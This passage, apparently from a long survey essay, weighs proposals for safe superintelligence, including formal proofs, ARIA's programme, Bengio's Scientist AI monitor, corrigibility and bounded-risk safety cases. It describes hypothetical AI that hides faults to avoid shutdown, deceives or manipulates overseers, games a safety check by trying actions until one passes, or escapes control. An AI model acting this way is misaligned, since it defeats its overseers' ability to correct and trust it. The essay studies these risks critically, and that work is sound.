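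It's also much harder to prove things about a neural network than about a program. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too big for current verification tools. One way round this is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which software examined a network that had learned to add and wrote a program that did the same thing. His team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. However, addition is easy to specify exactly, and nobody has an equally exact specification for good medical advice.

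### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, for example in running an energy grid. ARIA hoped this would help build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

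The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The plan had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress has proved this false.

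In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American programme is a good precedent, since its formally verified software held up under sustained attack by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

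ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027. By then it may have made important software much safer, but that is different from making a superintelligence safe. The programme first planned to put AI behind a gatekeeper, and now aims mostly to protect other things from AI. The technical work has benefited from faster progress than ARIA expected, but the hoped-for agreement to use gatekeepers has not been reached. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

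### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the danger to AI that pursues goals. They think current training produces such AI, because a model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one that learns from rewards may seek power to earn more of them. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could predict what a liar will do, for example, without lying itself. The proposal doesn't require anyone to prove that an agent's actions are harmless.

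Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop the idea, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a safety case from July 2026, is the most detailed account of the idea so far. It describes how training would differ from a language model's.

Suppose a thousand websites claim that a herbal tea cures colds. A language model trained on these pages learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would learn from records that each website *made the claim*, and its data would include as facts only things like direct measurements and proofs. One part of the system would suggest explanations for the records. These would always include the possibility that the tea works, and might also include that the websites sell tea. The predictor would give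 each explanation a probability. Training would push these probabilities towards those an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from reasonable prior beliefs and updating them correctly on all the data.

The training must also ignore whatever happens after anyone uses a prediction, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. For example, developers could not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, because a forecaster can improve its score by making its forecasts come true. The predictor could still consider the effects of its own answers. If it predicted that a bank would fail, customers might panic and cause the failure, but if it predicted that the bank would survive, that might also come true. Separate code that people could inspect would choose between such answers.

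Scientist AI could act as a check on other systems. Before an agent took an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of some specified harm with and without it. It would block the action if taking it raised the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, by more than a set amount. For example, raising the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the log-odds by about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block the action. But small increases can add up. Ten actions that each added 0.5 would pass individually, but together could multiply the odds of harm by about 150. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use, though they leave open how best to enforce it.

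This is only useful if the predictor is honest, and training might produce a deceptive one by accident. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how closely they match the ideal one. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that at every stage of training

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

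The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on whether *C* and *R* are small. The argument for a small *C* is that nothing in the training directly rewards harm, and the argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the example given, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and for serious harm to occur it must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

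Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on assuming that the mistakes are independent. A predictor with one false belief, such as that agreeing with distressed people always helps them, might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one predictor in 100 had that belief, the share would be about one in 100. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but they admit that nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Experiments could show that *R* is too large, but could not by themselves show that it is small enough.

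They also admit that defining harm so well that an optimiser couldn't exploit the definition would arguably solve alignment on its own. They think a rougher definition will do, because nothing trains the predictor to find loopholes in it. That seems reasonable for the predictor but much less so for an agent whose actions are being checked, since it could try one action after another until something passed. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or attacks like this.

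LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That could be true of the predictor alone. A strict check would still block some useful actions, and blocking an action can be unsafe, for example when it is needed to keep a power station running.

So far this is a design and an argument. For example, the step that separates claims from facts still has only a list of requirements and no finished algorithm. But the design addresses the cause of the problem more directly than most safety work does, and researchers can test parts of it on small systems.

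### Aguirre's limit on autonomy, generality and intelligence

Hatfield-Dodds thinks it would be very easy to turn a system like this into an agent, because the only difference between a tool and an agent is a trivial loop in which someone asks the system which action would best achieve a goal, has a robot carry out the answer, and repeats. Bengio and colleagues accept that people will build agents on top of the predictor, and LawZero is working on this itself, with the check built in. But anyone who got hold of the predictor could leave the check out. The predictor's honesty would not prevent misuse, since an attacker who wants to bring down a power grid would much prefer honest advice.

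Aguirre wants to stop people from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, which is how he describes AGI. He thinks AI that lacks at least one of these can be extremely useful and still remain under control. AlphaGo is superhuman but only plays Go, a driverless car acts on its own but only on roads, and a chatbot might advise on almost anything but leave people to decide what to do. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and expects them to transform medicine and science. He would therefore stop earlier than Kokotajlo's group, though he leaves open that humanity as a whole might later decide to go further.

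His proposal relies on law and hardware. Developers who combined all three properties at a high level would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. Governments would also cap the computation that anyone could use to train or run an AI. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how chips could help enforce the cap. A chip could be built to connect only to others on an approved list. It could also stop working after a certain amount of computation unless a regulator renewed its licence, or limit how fast a model ran.

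These controls would make it hard to run a huge number of fast agents, which is probably what matters most for superintelligence. They would do less to stop someone from adding the loop that turns a model into an agent. Counting a chip's operations doesn't show whether a model is answering a student's question or choosing the next step of a cyberattack. Liability deters companies with money to lose, but not someone who adds the loop anonymously.

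Aguirre's limit has also become harder to set. In March 2025 he could say that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but agents now handle long software jobs with little supervision. His limit, which would then mainly have stopped companies from building something new, might now force them to restrict products that people already use.

### Competition from unrestricted systems

Even if one of these designs works, someone can still build a system without its restrictions. Hatfield-Dodds expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A company that waits for proofs, or checks every action with a cautious predictor first, may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

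Supporters mostly answer this with regulation. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers above some level of risk or capability to show that their systems are safe. Tegmark would ban AGI that lacks quantitative safety limits, just as American law bans the sale of drugs without them. Both proposals have the same weakness as a prohibition, since they need governments to restrain companies that don't want to wait, and ARIA's experience with gatekeepers is not encouraging.

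The designs could still be useful without a ban. Researchers who have to rely on an AI they don't trust, as they would during a pause at human level, could safely use any of its work that came with a proof. An honest predictor might help them with the rest, including conceptual research that nobody can reliably check. In both cases, though, people would still have built the dangerous kind of system, and the restricted one would be working alongside it.

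A ban would give the designs a better chance, but it might not allow all of them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would still allow specialised systems, including many of Aguirre's tools. It would probably forbid a powerful Scientist AI, which would have to answer questions on almost any subject and need a very large training run.

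## What it could mean for a superintelligence to be safe

Somebody eventually has to judge that a superintelligence is safe, whether developers wait for agreement, learn as they build, pause at human level or insist on proof. Depending on who is using the word, "safe" could mean that the superintelligence aims for good outcomes, that people can always correct it, or that the chance of a catastrophe is below an agreed number. Some researchers think even meeting these standards would not be enough, since people could lose control of a society full of AI systems that all do as they are told.

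### Right values

The most demanding standard is that the system itself wants good outcomes and would pursue them with nobody watching. Pachocki calls this value alignment and distinguishes it from goal alignment, which is only whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it was given. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the fastest way is to drop the patients who are too ill to complain. An agent that is only goal-aligned might do that, but a value-aligned one would keep them on the list even if nobody told it to.

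The boundary between goal alignment and value alignment is blurry, as Pachocki admits, because an agent that takes a goal seriously has to work out what the person who set it wanted. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. Instructions can conflict, and a superintelligence will often face situations they don't cover. The best argument for value alignment as the standard is that good values would keep working after people could no longer supervise the system.

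Somebody still has to choose the AI's values, and Yudkowsky's proposal is called coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes an older wording, which adds the condition that they "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only to the extent that most people would want the same things under these conditions.

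In simple cases this is common sense. A woman with a cold asks for antibiotics, but she wouldn't want them if she knew that they don't work on viruses. It is much harder to say what she would want after a thousand years of careful thought about how people should treat animals. Her neighbour might think for just as long and disagree with her, and then the AI would have no coherent answer to act on. Arbital's example of something nearly everybody might agree on is that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but that leaves most questions about what the AI should do unanswered.

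The proposal's great advantage is that it doesn't lock in the moral opinions of whoever builds the system. Engineers in 1800 who gave a superintelligence their own values might have made slavery permanent. But the AI's conclusions would be extremely hard to check. If it announced that wiser people would want something that appals everyone today, people couldn't tell from their horror whether it was right, because the method is supposed to go beyond what people think today.

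Yudkowsky meant the proposal only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and nobody has that confidence today. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), his original paper, warns that without a technical solution it doesn't matter which target the designer picks.

Sutskever, who co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies should aim for something simpler, an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning anything that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient itself. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suspects that human empathy for animals comes from this. An AI might come to care about people in a similar way.

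His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, perhaps eventually quadrillions of them. With eight billion people and one quadrillion sentient AIs, humans would make up less than one in 100,000 of the beings the system cared about. If it counted them all equally, it could harm every human for a tiny benefit to the rest. Sutskever conceded that his target might not be the best one, and said only that it should be on a short list for companies to consider.

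Another weakness of his argument from empathy is that people feel for animals but still keep billions of them in factory farms. An AI that felt about people the way people feel about chickens would care somewhat about sentient life, but it would not be safe.

Sutskever also worries about giving any sensible-sounding value to a powerful enough system. If it single-mindedly pursued care for sentient life, he said, "we might not like the results". He would therefore like to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he isn't sure how. This is a significant concession, because a system with exactly the right values wouldn't need a cap.

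### Correctability

If nobody can be sure of getting a superintelligence's values right, people will want to be able to fix them later. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out what this requires in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible AI lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any AI it builds is corrigible too.

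An AI could resist correction even without a survival instinct. If its goal is to make as much steel as possible, it can predict that there will be less steel if its programmers switch it off or change its goal, so it has a reason to stop them. This is true even if it fully understands that they meant to give it a different goal, because understanding their intention doesn't change the goal it has.

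Programmers could penalise the AI for lying, but Soares and colleagues think this would be like adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The AI would still have a reason to mislead people, and would look for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover.

They study the problem in a toy version with a shutdown button. The AI acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. It scores points for its normal work if they leave the button alone, and for shutting down if they press it. Suppose a factory AI expects 100 points from normal work and 40 from shutting down, with a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. Its average is then 70 points. If hiding a fault from them lowers its score for normal work by 5 points but cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%, its average rises to 89.5, so it hides the fault. Raising the reward for shutting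 down to 160 points creates the opposite problem, because the AI then gains by causing a fault to make them press the button.

The obvious repair is to make both outcomes worth the same to the AI at all times. Whatever first action *a* it takes, it gets a bonus for shutting down of

*f*(*a*) = E(normal work | no press, *a*) − E(shutting down | press, *a*)

where E stands for the expected number of points. In the factory the bonus is 60, so the AI expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button. Hiding the fault would cost it 5 points and gain it nothing.

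Soares and colleagues prove that this removes the motive for that kind of trick, but they also find two serious flaws. One is that the AI won't give up anything, however small, to make its new machines obey the button, because the bonus cancels out whatever it would lose by leaving the button out. For example, it will build a crane without an off switch if that saves a penny.

The other flaw is that the AI can use the button to escape bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points for its normal work if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the bonus rises to match a score of 10, and the AI expects 10 points however the coin lands. In a more complicated setting, an AI might do something destructive after every disappointment so that people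 would shut it down.

In 2015 nobody had solved even this simple version, and Soares and colleagues doubted that any simple mixture of the two scores would work. Several proposals have followed. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down. Such an AI would have less reason to seize power, and its attempts to reach the off switch could warn people that it had acquired dangerous abilities. They also argue that it need not manipulate people into shutting it down.

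In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to make a corrigible version of nearly any goal. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could refuse updates without penalty, then chooses by that prediction, one step at a time. It gains nothing by actually blocking an update, because the prediction already assumes that it could. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small simulated grids and in language models prompted to follow it. Prompting can show that a model will follow such a rule when asked, but not that training would give a superintelligence this goal and no other.

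Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility the only goal an AI has. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose sole aim is to help a chosen person or group, its "principal", to understand, guide and correct it. If such an AI found a refrigerator door open, it would close the door and tell the owner, because the owner could easily warm the food later but couldn't reverse spoilage. If its principal told it to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask over what period and by what methods, and would make sure the principal could stop it at any time.

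The best argument for making an AI corrigible is that people might be able to correct a near miss. An AI with slightly wrong values will usually defend them, but a mostly corrigible AI might let people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt's basin of good deference builds on this older idea. Corrigibility also seems much simpler than everything people value, so training may have a better chance of getting it roughly right.

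Harms has since become less confident. He found that a formula he had proposed for corrigibility would give an AI a reason to ruin the universe, a mistake that other researchers who read his work had apparently also missed. He now also thinks developers would soon run out of visible flaws to correct, long before the AI was safe in unfamiliar situations. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, who has also worked at MIRI, doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave any better on an early attempt.

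A perfectly corrigible AI would still do harm if its principal wanted it to. Potham and Harms give an example in which the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and the AI refuses. They label the refusal incorrigible, because the AI is pursuing a goal other than preserving its principal's power to correct it. To deal with bad principals, they propose certification, audits, legal liability, and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. The technical limits fit poorly with the rest of the proposal, because a principal who can't lift them can't fully correct the AI.

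### Bounded risk

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations can limit how often a machine may fail without having to worry about what it wants. According to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the United States requires fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor. Engels, Baek and colleagues would like similar limits for superintelligence.

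Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. The name comes from a story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test because he had calculated that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and put his estimate at under three in 100,000. A May 2025 news report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, says he recalled a figure slightly less than one in three million, which is about ninety times smaller.

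According to PC Gamer, Tegmark told companies, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." A numerical estimate of the risk would let people who disagree about AI agree in advance on what would stop a launch. It would also make it easier to compare projects and harder for a company to hide a large risk behind a word like "responsible".

The estimates so far differ widely. Tegmark's is about 90%, while Engels and colleagues cite 10% to 20% from Amodei and a negligible figure from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and recommends trying to quantify the chance that each promising control method succeeds.

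A limit also has to specify a period. If the chance of losing control is *p* each year and stays the same, the chance of losing it at some point in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

A 1% yearly risk of losing control adds up to about 39% over 50 years, and a 0.1% yearly risk adds up to about 5%. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the "control half-life", the time after which there is an even chance that people are still in control. That is about 69 years at 1% a year and 693 years at 0.1%. Keeping the total risk over 50 years below one in a million would require a yearly risk below about one in 50 million.

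Developers would then have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the real risk is below the limit. A safety case starts with a precise claim, for example that running a certain system in a certain data centre for a year has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. It breaks this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results, proofs, or debates between AI systems about whether the claim is true. It also lists its assumptions so that reviewers can challenge each one.

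A safety case for a weak system can rest mainly on the claim that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, but nobody could honestly claim that about a superintelligence. Its safety case would have to show either that safeguards would stop it or that it wouldn't try because it has good values or is corrigible. Potham and Harms, for instance, want their tests to lead to a safety case that corrigibility prevents a loss of control. Developers who set a limit on risk would therefore still have to answer the harder questions about the system's goals.

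Could they simply test the system many times? If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, and *n* independent trials all go well, the highest risk that is still plausible at the usual 95% level comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, developers can say the risk is probably below 1%. To show it is below one in a million, they would need about three million failure-free trials.

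Developers could run that many trials by copying the AI. Ten thousand copies could finish three million one-hour trials in under two weeks. But the trials also have to be independent and representative. Identical copies share the same flaws, so three million successes may provide little more evidence than the first thousand. A representative trial of whether a superintelligence would take over the world would have to give it a real chance to do so, and if it did, developers might not be able to run another.

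By the same formula, nuclear engineers would need about 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage to show that they had met their limit. Instead, they measure how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, and use those rates to calculate the risk for the whole reactor. This works because they know what the parts do and how one failure leads to another. Nobody knows this about the weights of an AI model, so we can't calculate its risk the same way.

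### The safety of the whole society

A superintelligence could meet any of these standards and still leave people with little say over their future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

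AI could remove all of these needs at once. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear losing to a faster rival. Nobody has to plan this. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that civilisation can drift away from human interests even while every AI follows its instructions. Those instructions might be to find the cheapest supplier, raise taxes from the most profitable firms, or keep news readers interested.

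In the milder version people stay rich but lose influence, because AI systems make most of the decisions and use most of the resources. In the worse version AI systems also outbid people for land and energy, until people can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

The usual remedies can move the problem somewhere else. If governments tax AI companies and give everyone an income, people will have money, but they will depend on the state for it, and the state will no longer need them for revenue. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* has this weakness. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever described a private version in which everyone has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics, and sends them a short report, to which they reply "Great, keep it up". Each person is in charge of their AI but is "no longer a participant". The only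 lasting solution he offered was for people to become partly AI through brain implants, which he said he didn't like.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these stories move towards disaster without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, all of which make things worse. Real societies also have loops that slow a technology down, because people notice what is happening, organise, and change the law. Jedlička finds support in military history for the view that an invention only makes something possible, and people decide whether to do it.

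This is a good reason not to treat the drift as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply. Resistance has usually worked because somebody needed the people who were resisting. A strike threatens a factory only while it needs workers, so people who wait until AI can replace them may find that they have lost their most effective way to resist. No earlier technology could replace nearly all human work, so history is less reassuring than Jedlička suggests. It still suggests that resistance would do the most good early.

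The argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of aligned AI than to others. AI systems that only follow instructions would do nothing about the drift, while systems with good values might warn people and help them coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues are right that aligning AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough, but a superintelligence that cared about human freedom might well be a powerful ally.

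The biggest weakness of this standard is that nobody can say exactly when a society has failed it. People often give up influence voluntarily, for example by letting a phone choose their route to work. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions how to tell useful help from a harmful loss of influence and where the point of no return might be. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss.

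### A cure for malaria that nobody understands

Suppose a group of governments asks a superintelligence to end malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year. It designs a microbe that would spread among mosquitoes and stop them from carrying the parasite. Nobody could recall the microbe once it was released. The superintelligence's explanation is 40,000 pages long, and no biologist can follow its argument that the microbe would be harmless to everything else.

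If the system has good values and understands the biology, the governments should release the microbe. People who knew what the system knew would want them to, so coherent extrapolated volition would also favour releasing it. But an AI that meant to kill everyone with the microbe could hand over the same 40,000 pages. The governments would know whether to release it only if they already knew they could trust the system.

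A corrigible system would warn them that the release would be irreversible, and might offer a version that died out after a few months. If they approved the original anyway, it would go ahead. The system would have been fully corrigible, since they could have stopped it at any time before the release. But if the microbe had a flaw, nobody could correct it afterwards.

A regulator with a limit of one in a million would have to refuse to approve the microbe. Nobody can test it on three million separate Earths, tests in mosquito cages don't represent a whole planet, and the safety case would lack an argument that reviewers could follow. The refusal might still be a terrible mistake. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as malaria causes in five days. By that measure alone, a risk many times higher would be worth taking,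 but the measure leaves out future generations, and the regulator wouldn't know the real risk.

Releasing one microbe would hardly change how much influence people have. But if it worked, governments would ask for another plan and read less of it, and after twenty successes a health ministry might no longer employ any biologists who could object to the next plan. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment would therefore care less about the microbe than about who approved it and whether those people could still have refused.

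The sharpest conflict is between good values and correctability. Suppose the governments refuse to allow the microbe's release because of an unfounded rumour. A corrigible system would accept that, and 600,000 people would die in the following year. A system that cared only about good outcomes might manipulate the governments or release the microbe without their consent. Suppose instead that one government orders a version that kills people in a rival country. A system with good values would refuse, but a purely corrigible one would obey once it had checked that the government understood the consequences, unless it had a built-in limit.

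People who trust the builders of a superintelligence less than its future owners will tend to prefer correctability, and people who trust the owners less will tend to prefer good values. A developer could try to combine the two, but would still have to decide which comes first when they conflict. Harms doesn't want to combine them because he fears an AI's other goals would give it reasons to escape correction.

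### What people could check in advance

None of these standards lets people check everything before they run the system.

| Standard | What people could check beforehand | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Right values | Which values the developers are aiming for, and who chose them | Whether the system has those values |
| Correctability | Whether a goal, written as mathematics, gives an AI a reason to resist | Whether training has produced that goal |
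| Bounded risk | Any proofs, and the logic of the safety case | Any figure that depends on trials of the system |
| Safety of the whole society | Which decisions the law reserves for people | How influence shifts over years of use |

Correctability is easier to test in advance than good values are. Soares and colleagues found the crane problem and the coin problem on paper, long before anyone could build an AI capable of either behavior. Coherent extrapolated volition has no comparable test, because nobody can work out the right answer to compare with the AI's. But a goal that passes such a test is useful only if the system has that goal, and developers can't verify this with today's training methods.

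If people can specify the harm and model the setting accurately, formal guarantees would allow the most thorough check that the risk stays within a limit. Otherwise, much of the evidence in a safety case has to come from running the system in a contained laboratory, and by then it is too late if the system can escape.

People would mostly have to watch what happened to society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. People could use these measures to notice a problem while they still had enough influence to act on it, but nobody yet knows what levels should count as a warning.

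## Whether human-level AI is a stage at which development can stop

A pause at human level, such as the one in *AI 2040*, is possible only if AI can stay about as capable as top human experts for years without becoming a superintelligence. But AI might never be at human level in any useful sense, because it overtakes people at different tasks at different times. Or it might be at human level only briefly, because it speeds up the research that produces its successors and nobody manages to stop the speedup.

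### Jaggedness

In 2014 Bostrom distinguished fairly sharply between machines that beat people at particular tasks and machines that could replace people. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he notes that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators are better at arithmetic. But he says some profound issues arise only with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board".

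Pachocki says an AI can become very useful or very dangerous well before it matches people at everything, because it "just needs to surpass enough" of their abilities. OpenAI's models, for example, are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, yet when OpenAI looked at its researchers' use of agents in August 2026, high-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents did. Pachocki adds that as AI overtakes people at more tasks, it gets harder to say how capable it is.

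Suppose an AI overtakes the best human experts in computer security in 2026, in mathematics in 2027, in law in 2029, and in judging which research is worth doing in 2032. It reaches human level in all four fields only in 2032, after six more years of progress in computer security. If governments stopped development in 2026, they would have an AI too weak for most of the safety research they wanted from it. If they waited until 2032, they would have one vastly superhuman at attacking computers.

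The most important date is when AI overtakes people at AI research, because AI can then speed up everything else. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast this separately from human-level AI in general. They say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. All of them expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of an AI that beats top experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, AI will be able to take over AI research before it reaches human level at everything else, though perhaps not long before.

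The order in which AI capabilities develop is partly a choice. Pachocki thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that, but the company prioritizes automating AI and alignment research.

*AI 2040*, by a group that includes Lifland and colleagues, describes the United States and China making their deal in 2029. Under the new forecast, that would be about two years after AI could take over AI research. The group now wants an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement.

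### How fast AI could improve itself

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, as METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, explains in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some use it whenever better AI helps to produce better AI. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for research that needs no people. The note, written by two of the nine economists who produced the paper, avoids the term and considers whether the feedback from better AI to further AI progress is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

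The research organisation Forethought published a simple model of this in 2025. It assumes that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays the same. In the model, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles, including the work people did before AI took over. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do research twice as fast.

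Each doubling of quality needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the AI now works at twice the speed. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the last. If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 1, it needs twice as much research and takes exactly as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs about 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long.

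These small differences soon add up. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and if the first takes six months, the rest follow like this:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 1 year 8 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7 years | 27 years |

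The equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, is the extreme case where *r* is infinite.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated it at about 1.4 for computer vision, one of the few fields with good data. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought put *r* between about 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, the ten doublings in the table would take just over three years. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and progress from software alone would soon almost stop.

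This range is too wide to show whether a human-level stage would last months or decades. The historical data come from human researchers who also got more chips every year, so it is hard to separate the effect of their ideas from the effect of the chips. *r* should also fall as software approaches its limits. Nobody knows how many doublings separate an AI at the level of top experts from a superintelligence.

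A low *r* would not hold AI at human level either. The model assumes a fixed number of chips, but companies keep buying more, so AI could go on improving even if software research by itself was slowing down.

The growth of AI labour could also make the period in which people and AIs contribute similar amounts of research very short. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. That could mean roughly 25-fold growth a year. At that rate, if AIs did 1% as much research as people at the start, they would do a quarter as much a year later and about six times as much a year after that.

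MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They compare this to the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. People would not think or negotiate any faster. A human-level stage might therefore be too short for governments to agree on what to do next, even if AIs did decades' worth of research during it.

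### Whether a shortage of computing power would slow it down

AI researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, which requires chips. If experiments limit the pace of research, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists would ask how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose that the two are equally important to begin with, that computing power stays fixed, and that *L* is the amount of research labour, starting at 1. One common formula for the speed of progress is

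(½*L*^*ρ* + ½)^(1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how easily one replaces the other. If *ρ* is ½, a hundred times as much labour makes progress about 30 times as fast. If *ρ* is −1, the same labour doesn't quite double it, and no amount of labour ever could.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily in the basic version of their model, but not in a version that accounts for the growing size of the AI models researchers have to experiment on. The evidence is limited because the data cover only four companies, and AI did little of their research during those years.

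Pachocki's account of OpenAI's history suggests that computing power is a serious constraint. He says significant improvements in algorithms tend to accompany access to more computing power, and he sees most of them as discoveries made on the way to larger models. An OpenAI post called *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also describes computing power as a limit that may matter more once other limits disappear. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI agents can't account for all of the increase.

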